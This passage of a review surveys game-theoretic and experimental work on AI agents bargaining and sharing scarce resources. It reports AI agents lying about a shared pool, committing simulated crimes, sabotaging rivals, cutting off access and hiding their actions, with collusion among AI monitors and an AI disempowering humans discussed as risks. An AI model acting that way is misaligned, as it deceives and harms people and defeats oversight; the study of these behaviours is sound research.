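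Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c = 10, and in each round without AGI the countries earn 3 each if neither accelerates and 2 each if both do, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. Under grim trigger, neither country gains by breaking the agreement as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any given round is no more than one half. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the threat of punishment to deter cheating. The model holds this chance constant, but Abraham and colleagues note that it could change as knowledge accumulates. If it rises, an agreement that both countries would keep at first could collapse as AGI gets closer. The example also assumes that, until AGI arrives, the countries earn more when neither accelerates than when both do. If the reverse were true, both would prefer to race for as long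 as AGI seemed far away.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, reaches a bleaker conclusion about repetition. It models the race between the United States and China, starting with a single round in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. It then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is compatible with the formula above, which describes what patient players could achieve if every round started from the same position. In a real race, a country that falls behind in one round may enter the next with less power to retaliate.

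Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when it includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result by raising c. In both cases, the prospect of a shared disaster makes cooperation possible when the threat of retaliation could not. But the two governments would have to agree on how large the danger is, and each would need a way to verify that the other was holding back.

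### Programs that read each other

Agents may be able to cooperate without expecting to meet again if each can check what the other is about to do. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

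*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a program of Tennenholtz's that it calls CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot makes it defect and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is thus an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once.

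CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Equally cooperative programs written separately by two companies would almost certainly defect against each other. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave. A later version, DupocBot, searches all proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it, because if the rules of proof are sound, a program that provably cooperates with DupocBot will do so.

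Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they search far enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a short enough proof of the statement "both programs cooperate", both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional claim by examining the code. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this still works when the programs can search only proofs of limited length.

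Kalai and colleagues (2010) studied agents whose promises can depend on each other's promises. As Clifton summarises the result, such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided that they can also act on a shared random signal. In the contest over 100 units, each agent can guarantee itself 40 on average by fighting, so any split inside the bargaining range could be an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which split the agents will choose.

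*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different systems may implement commitments in incompatible ways. An agent might instead know only how its rival answered some test questions, or that both run on models from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs multiplied. They regard this as a warning because they are considering cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other on people's behalf.

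Language models can already read the code of simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that act partly at random.

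This level of accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it judges that another agent's program will cooperate, and it judges correctly with probability a. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use (5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), a cooperative program scores 3a on average and a defecting one scores 5(1 − a) + a. Cooperating is better when a is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to fool a reader, and a rival might well write its program to do so.

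In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for ten successive games and let each read its opponent's previous program. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over. Open code did not reliably favour honest agents, and after the first game their programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on its past moves.

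Reading a rival's code can also reveal secrets the rival needs to keep, like Japan's war plans in 1904. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) studied agents that avoid this problem by disclosing their secrets only if the other agent first commits to a particular agreement. In Clifton's example, a state reveals its military strength and a secret weapon on condition that its rival does not use the information about the weapon. The two then hold a lottery that gives the state the same chance of winning as a war would have. If agents can make such conditions binding, an efficient equilibrium always exists, even when they start with private information.

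People cannot forget a war plan once they have seen it, but AI systems might send copies of themselves to inspect each other and report only what they need to reach a bargain. Each side would have to be sure that the copy it inspected accurately represented the agent that would later act, and that its rival's copy reported nothing beyond what the bargain required.

### Agents that change their own goals

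An agent could also make itself want to keep its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises a woman, Alice, a reward if she cooperates. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward takes away 4. Once she has cooperated, the AI gets 10 if it withholds the reward and only 6 if it gives it. Alice foresees that the AI will withhold the reward, so she refuses to cooperate. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise takes away 5, withholding the reward is worth only 5 and the AI will give it. Alice then cooperates, and the AI ends up with 6 by its old goals, instead of nothing.

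A change like this could make a rising power's promises believable, because an AI whose goals have really changed will still want to keep its word when nobody can force it to. But the AI has to make the change while it still needs other people's trust. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI far stronger than everyone around it would have no reason to alter its goals, because it would not need to care how others treat it.

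Others must also be able to see at least part of the AI's goals. In a story that opens the paper, an AI worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism that will switch it back to its original goals, and it spends a lot of computation searching for one. Outsiders would find it even harder to rule out such a mechanism. The ability to change goals can also weaken trust, because a long record of honesty is less reassuring when the agent could later rewrite itself.

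Clifton mentions that two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Neither would then have to depend on the other's goodwill. But both would have to understand the successor well enough to trust it, and would have to give it enough power to overrule either of them.

### Contracts, courts and property

A third party can enforce an agreement between agents that cannot read or rewrite each other. Tewolde and colleagues tested two such arrangements in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

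Under a contract, the agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2. Defecting alone then yields 1 and cooperating alone yields 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Under mediation, each agent can let a mediator choose for it, using a publicly known rule. If the mediator cooperates for both agents when both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone, delegating is never worse than defecting.

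Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among the capable models in the test. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, the four arrangements they tested became more effective, so selection for selfish success did not undermine them. The agents mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest. However, the rules of the game guaranteed the payments, so the agents did not have to wonder whether anyone would enforce a contract. The experiment shows that language models will use a binding agreement when they have one, but not how they would get one outside a game.

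Existing legal systems might offer a way to make agents' promises binding. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and a misaligned AI system of roughly human-level power are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the AI has no legal rights. Humans can try to shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI can try to disempower humans.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
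|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two sides that each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. A promise of peace doesn't help, because a successful attack leaves nobody to enforce it. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. Courts could then make people pay an AI for its work, and the AI could keep what it earned. Both sides could begin with small trades that risk little, and each would gain an income that a war would destroy.

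Suppose trade eventually adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace. Holding back is then worth 5,500 if the other side does the same, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which both sides can still attack out of fear, so the rights create an opportunity for peace but don't guarantee it.

A far stronger party can ignore the law, because courts depend on someone who can overpower those who disobey. An AI that could do most human work itself would also gain less from trade. If its gain from trade fell from 2,500 to 1,000, peace would be worth 4,000 to it and it would do better by attacking. Peace would fail even if only one side reached this point, because the other would expect an attack and prefer to fight back. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about AI systems that humans still have some chance of defeating. Property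 rights might even shorten the period in which humans have that chance, by letting AI systems accumulate resources. The law may not bind humans reliably either, because a legislature that grants AI systems rights can repeal them.

Courts might last longer if many AI systems relied on them in dealing with each other. None of these systems would then want to destroy the courts, though they might still agree to stop enforcing people's property rights.

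### When both sides commit

The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose two evenly matched agents are again dividing 100 units, and a fight is worth 40 to each. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to fight unless it gets 60. If both stay flexible, each gets 50. If only one commits, the other can do no better than the remaining 40, so it gives in.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
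|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 40 (fight) |

An agent that commits gets 10 more units if its rival is flexible, and does no worse than it would by giving in if its rival has committed, so both may commit. Their demands then add up to 120, so they fight and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each.

A more destructive fight makes commitment riskier but may not prevent it. If the fight left each agent with 20 units, committing would still be the better bet for an agent that put the chance that its rival had committed below one third. If both agents thought so, both would commit, and the fight that each considered unlikely would happen. Clifton points out that no amount of credibility removes this danger, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what the other has chosen.

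An agent that visibly commits before its rival does can claim the larger share. Each agent therefore wants to go first, which writers on AI conflict call a commitment race. Studying a rival takes time, so agents have an incentive to commit before they understand their rivals. A slower agent can try to protect itself by committing never to give in to anyone who committed first. If its rival has already committed to taking the larger share, the two commitments guarantee the fight that both wanted to avoid.

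Mutual inspection can make the race worse. A program might demand 60 without reading anything about its opponent. A more sophisticated program that reads this code will calculate that it can get no more than 40, and will accept that. The crude program wins because it cannot respond to anything its rival does, but if both sides use such a program, they will fight.

In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies a model in which both sides get nothing in any period when their commitments are incompatible. When the parties bargain only once, if they commit to any demand in equilibrium, it is for the whole prize. If they bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which patient parties lose almost nothing to conflict, provided that making a commitment reduces a party's payoff only slightly.

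Agents could also include a fallback in their commitments. For example, each could demand 60 but agree to use another procedure if their demands clash. Clifton describes a hierarchy of such procedures, each used if the one before it fails. The fallbacks must match, however. If one agent's fallback is an even split and the other's is a division according to military strength, they will disagree about which fallback to use. Clifton also suggests giving the people who oversee early AI systems guidance on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage, so that the systems do not lock themselves into dangerous demands.

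Agents that are better able to commit also have more reason to make threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose his departure is worth $300 to her. If she cannot commit, she has no reason to pay for the advertisements once Bob has refused, so he can ignore her. If she can commit and Bob gives in four times out of five, the threat is worth 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 100 = $220 to her on average, so she makes it. One time in five, she spends $100 to harm Bob and gains nothing.

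### Making failed bargains less harmful

If agents cannot avoid every clash, they might at least reduce the damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the instructions people give their agents that leave every party at least as well off as before, no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained.

Suppose A and B each send an agent to divide the 100 units. If the agents fail to agree, they will fight, and each side will get 40 on average. A and B can arrange beforehand that, whenever their agents would have fought, they will toss a coin for the whole stock instead. If the agents would have settled on 55–45, that settlement stands. If they would have fought, each side now expects 50 instead of 40. Neither A nor B has to estimate the chance of a fight or which side had the stronger position.

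This works only if the agents bargain as though failure would still lead to a fight. An agent that treated failure as a harmless coin toss would refuse any share below 50, and A or B could then lose a favourable settlement it would have got under the old arrangement. Each side must also be able to verify that the other's agent has the right instructions, and the loser of the toss must hand over the stock. Safe Pareto improvements therefore need some of the same power to commit that creates the danger.

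A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement that requires changing only one of the agents. Bob could have an AI agent negotiate for him and make it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The threat is just as likely to succeed and costs her just as much if it fails, so it is still worth $220 to her. But if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, his business is not harmed.

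Alice may still choose the original threat, because both threats are equally good for her. Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse more often and Bob would suffer more attacks. The surrogate goal also works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burned money. Even when it works, Bob may lose his market, because a surrogate goal protects him when a threat is carried out but not when his agent gives in.

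Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each pair an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. A model succeeds if it gives in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals. The fresh context matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might be less inclined to give in.

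The two methods matched the models' responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. A model with a surrogate goal should not, for example, start trying to stop people from wasting money when nobody has made a threat. The researchers did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026, so newer models may respond differently to fine-tuning. The tests covered only the target's side, so they did not establish whether an agent in Alice's position would believe the surrogate goal was real or choose to threaten it.

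## What artificial agents do with a scarce shared resource

Agents can make binding promises only if somebody has built a mechanism for them, such as a court, a contract system or a way to read each other's code. Many resources lack such a mechanism. In what economists call a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, an aquifer or a pool of computing power, several parties draw on one stock, and each withdrawal leaves less for the rest.

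In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users of an unregulated shared resource will ruin it, because each keeps everything they take but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities can avoid this. Successful ones negotiated rules, monitored each other's use, and punished offenders with sanctions that started small and grew heavier with repeated offences. Since 2017, researchers have given artificial agents the same problem, usually without any of these tools.

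### Two agents and an orchard

Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and score a point for each apple they collect. An apple regrows a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it, so the agents can't permanently exhaust the supply. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

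The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They became aggressive when apples regrew slowly and mostly left each other alone when apples regrew quickly. They also fired at each other more when a hit removed the rival for longer. When further training changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more.

A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose each agent collects one apple every ten steps when they share the orchard, and a lone agent collects two in the same time. An agent that spends ten steps hunting down its rival gives up one apple. It then gains only half an apple if the rival is removed for 5 steps, but two and a half if the rival is removed for 25. If apples regrow so fast that both agents are already picking as quickly as they can, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival.

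Gathering therefore supports a narrow version of the view that abundance prevents conflict. When apples were very abundant, even the agents most inclined to attack did not learn to do so, because the apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. But an agent that could build more pickers would not be limited to the rate at which one agent can pick.

Patient agents were more aggressive than impatient ones, because time spent aiming is rewarded only later. This reverses the usual result for repeated games, where patience supports cooperation. Each agent in Gathering treated its rival as part of its surroundings and did not reason about how the rival would respond to an attack.

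Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, which limits how complicated a behaviour they can learn. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are present. The effects differ because a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which is hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the result is weak evidence about how much a modern system would cooperate. But it does show that greater learning capacity can make agents either more aggressive or more cooperative, even in two games whose payoffs both often form a Prisoner's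 Dilemma.

### When the orchard can run out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, also at DeepMind, changed the orchard so that agents could destroy it. An apple now regrew only if others remained within two squares. The chance of regrowth at each step was 10 per cent with more than four apples in that range and 1 per cent with one or two. Agents that stripped a patch therefore lost it until the game reset.

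An agent that had a small map to itself learned to harvest it sustainably. Twelve agents on a larger map went through three phases:

- **Naivety:** For about 900 games, the agents were too clumsy to do much harm. They wandered about, found that firing brought no benefit, and left plenty of apples.
- **Tragedy:** They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
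- **Maturity:** From about game 1,500, they learned to fire at each other over the few remaining apples, and later fired even when apples were less scarce. Sustainability recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

Fighting helped preserve the apples because each hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps, leaving fewer agents harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended. So the agents preserved the apples by keeping each other away from them, not by agreeing to take less.

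In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out, and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. The armed agent had a reason to leave apples on the ground because it would collect the next crop, and it scored higher than the others.

On maps where all the agents could fire the beam and each region had a single entrance, agents could guard regions more easily and their harvests became more unequal. On one such map, where some regions were richer than others, the first agent to learn to guard a region kept its advantage. Perolat and colleagues also estimated the results if each agent made a single, permanent choice about whether to use the beam. Each agent scored higher by using it, whatever the others chose, but the average score was highest when seven agents did not use it.

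### Language models and a shared energy reserve

The agents in these games had to discover from scratch that a stock can run out. Large language models have learned from text that includes a great deal about overfishing. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested them in GovSim, a simulation in which groups of models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

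In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which depletion begins. Four copies of one model each play a household that needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a night and generates 7.25 kWh by day. To cover the gap, each can draw 2.75 kWh from a shared reserve, a total of 11 kWh for the group. A household can also use less electricity or give some of its own to the reserve. It buys whatever it still lacks from the grid, but is instructed to limit these purchases.

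The reserve refills according to the formula

replenishment = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. Replenishment is greatest when the reserve is half full. The reserve starts there, with 30 kWh out of 60, and the researchers changed only r between the four main conditions.

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 were each tested in ten runs of 24 rounds per condition. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later capacity for the whole group, but it was not asked to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they were not told when the game would end.

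| Most the reserve can regain in a round | Group's need in a round | Average shortfall below the most productive level |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5%, depending on the model |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% to 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed and depleted it when it could not. In the scarcest condition, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and the average round in which this happened ranged from 14 to 20, depending on the model. This depletion caused their later shortages, and more than 90 per cent of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the game.

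Small savings by each household would have preserved the reserve. If every household draws its full 2.75 kWh in the scarcest condition and gives nothing back, the reserve falls from 30 kWh to about 28 after one round and 22 after four, and runs out in the tenth, even without wear on the equipment. If each household instead draws 2.29 kWh, saving about 0.46 kWh a night, or less than 5 per cent of what it uses, the reserve stays at 30 kWh.

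Selfishness alone does not explain why the agents failed to make this saving. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what households would do if each cared only about its own service, now and in the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which makes service ten rounds away worth about 60 per cent as much as service now, selfish households preserve the reserve. With a factor of 0.90, which lowers that figure to about 35 per cent, they drain the reserve much as the models did. These results are approximate because the calculation considers only strategies in which a household always contributes, saves and requests the same fractions. But they suggest that selfish agents could have kept the reserve healthy if they had valued their future service enough.

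### One agent with more power

Everyone in the energy game has equal access to the reserve. Borah changed this in a simulation based on an experiment with human volunteers that Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120. After each round, whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The game lasts at most twelve rounds. Each agent's payoff in a round is

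(amount taken ÷ 3) + (amount left in the pool ÷ 4)

An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25, while each of the other three agents loses 0.75. This is a social dilemma, although every agent has a reason to hold back because the pool can regrow.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second, one of them is a "boss" that chooses after seeing what the others took. In the third, this agent is a "king" that can take everything left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Each entry is based on five runs.

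| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, a boss lowered the survival rate by 34.5 per cent, a king by 72.7 per cent, and a king who could lie by 87.3 per cent. The only difference between a boss and a king is the $30 limit, so the limit did much to protect the pool. Letting the king lie lowered survival further, but by less than removing the limit did. In the six models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, which encouraged the others to take less and leave more for the king.

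When Borah renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" for two of the models, the results hardly changed, so the models were not simply acting out what they had read about kings. Borah also found that pools collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share, but this correlation is partly arithmetic, because a leader that takes nearly everything ends the game at once.

### Understanding the resource and sharing it

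An agent may ruin a resource because it doesn't understand how the resource regrows, or because it understands but still wants more for itself. Better information would help the first kind of agent, but the second needs a reason to hold back.

Perolat and colleagues could separate the two, because an agent that had the orchard to itself learned to preserve it. When twelve agents shared it, the problem was competition, because rivals would take any apples that one agent spared. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make this distinction, because poor planning, an incomplete understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could all have produced the same decline. When they gave the models more time to reason in the scarcest condition, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46 per cent to 10 per cent, but GPT and Grok did not improve.

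Borah tested six models' understanding with 50 questions on each of four skills. In the test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, but its pools never lasted beyond the second round when there was a king. o4-mini detected every false announcement in the test, but its groups collapsed in every run with a lying king. All six models were correct at least 92 per cent of the time when asked whether taking resources immediately or holding back would yield more over several rounds.

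A king that empties the pool early harms itself as well as the peasants. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, which leaves $75. If the king takes $15, it gets 20 points, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool. If it takes all $75, it gets 25 points and the game ends. A king that took $15 in each of twelve rounds would get 240 points. A greedy king therefore has a reason to empty the pool in the last round, which is roughly what GPT-4o and o3 did in their most successful runs. GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first round, which greed does not explain if the model understood the resource.

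Some models seem able to work out the sustainable amount when asked, but do not use it when deciding how much to take. Borah found that Llama-3.3-70B wrote about balancing extraction with conservation in runs where it took $60 at once. If this is the problem, prompting agents to think about the future might help more than teaching them how the resource works. Borah reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did something similar in repeated common-pool games, and that their agents managed the resource better than short-sighted ones.

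The peasants had a different reason to take too much. In a small sample of GPT-5's written reasoning, peasants often argued that restraint was futile because the king could take whatever they left. This kind of fear is one of the two motives for overuse in a social dilemma. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its choices, but here it fits the payoffs, since a peasant that expects the pool to collapse gains by taking its share first. Explaining the growth rule again would not reassure such a peasant, but limiting how much the king can take might.

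### Many agents that act alike

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource when none of them dominates or wants to harm the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, roughly one per 20,000 requests.

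Each agent has a reason to ask more often, because asking twice as often as the others gives it about twice as many chances to get through. But when all of them ask twice as often, none gains an advantage over the others, and the system has more requests to turn away. The total of 117 comes from a single run, and Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled with better coordination, so the scale of the loss is uncertain.

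Anthropic attributes the failure to how alike the agents are. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". People in the same queue would probably vary more, and some would wait or try later, which would give the system time to recover.

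The programs described in the last section could read each other's code before they chose, and they cooperated when they recognised an exact copy of themselves. The four households in the energy game were also copies of one model, but they drained the reserve together. Similarity helps when agents can use it to predict each other and choose restraint. Otherwise, when one agent takes too much, the others probably will too.

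### Simulated towns

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, the startup Emergence AI's account of its first study in May 2026, describes five simulated towns, each with a town hall, a library and a police station. Ten agents lived in each town for about two weeks and had to earn energy through their actions to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and hoarding, but the software allowed agents to break them.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
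|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |

These results are weak evidence about scarcity. Emergence AI did not compare towns with more and less energy, so nobody can tell how many of the crimes were over resources. The figures come from one run that the company considered representative, though it says it ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes. It also says it is not making causal claims about the models. *Emergence World*, the company's technical paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), adds that live news and weather fed into the towns, which makes it harder to trace the agents' behavior to any single cause.

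The agents in the town that ran on GPT-5-mini committed almost no crimes, but they died. According to Emergence AI, they failed to do what they needed to survive. A peaceful group can therefore still manage its resources disastrously, so a low crime count doesn't show that agents can share.

Emergence AI released a second study in September. Barkley (2026) describes it in a Bloomberg report, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The company exposed seven towns of agents to shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. The report contains no results on how the agents used resources, so it adds little on scarcity.

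### Communication, monitoring and sanctions

Ostrom's work suggests that many of these groups failed partly because the experiments left out the tools human communities use to manage shared resources successfully. The households in the energy game could not talk to each other, see who had drawn too much, or penalise anyone. In the games with a king, the king could see what the peasants took, but the peasants had no way to punish the king. When the king could also misreport the size of the pool, the peasants lost reliable information about the resource, and survival rates fell further.

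The $30 limit on the boss is the closest these games come to a rule for sharing the resource. GPT-5's groups survived every run with the limit and none without it. The software enforced the limit perfectly, as it did the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested, but a human fishery with a catch limit needs people to monitor the catch.

The beam in Perolat and colleagues' orchard resembles a sanction but lacks most of what made sanctions useful in Ostrom's communities. It removes any agent it hits for 25 steps, however many apples that agent has taken, and agents fire it to get more apples, not to enforce a rule. It therefore gives agents a reason to dodge or shoot first, whereas a graduated penalty would give them a reason to take less.

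Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using a system, but does not report testing one on the job queue. It warns that success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Talking may help agents find a rule, but they still need a reason to follow it. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

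Agents may also be reluctant to enforce rules. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to punish a cheat, and the resulting restraint gains each of four agents, including the punisher, half a point. The group gains 1 point overall, but the punisher loses half a point, so each agent would rather leave the job to another. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), whose work Borah summarises, found that language models built to reason at length tended to free-ride in this way, opting out of punishment that would lower their own score. Designers could reward one agent for monitoring, or build the penalties into the system that allocates the resource, so that enforcement does not depend on volunteers.

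## Whether more capable models settle conflicts more often

The language models that depleted shared reserves and pools varied in age and size, so newer models might do better. A more capable agent should be better at seeing what a fight would waste, guessing what its rival wants and thinking of a deal, but it should also be better at winning the fight. Experiments up to 2026 have produced conflicting results on which effect is larger, partly because researchers measured different things and partly because models that differ in capability always differ in other ways too.

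### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. The researchers separately instructed three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

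The agents could not divide what they were competing for, since the program could not end up in three languages at once. Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, although they were only following their own instructions. The agents sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised their actions, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

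Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution; the rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes, or about 118 out of 120, ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. The newer models also settled sooner, mostly within two hours, while the two older ones left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours.

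In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised in writing, removed the sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, though two states in a dispute have nobody comparable to ask.

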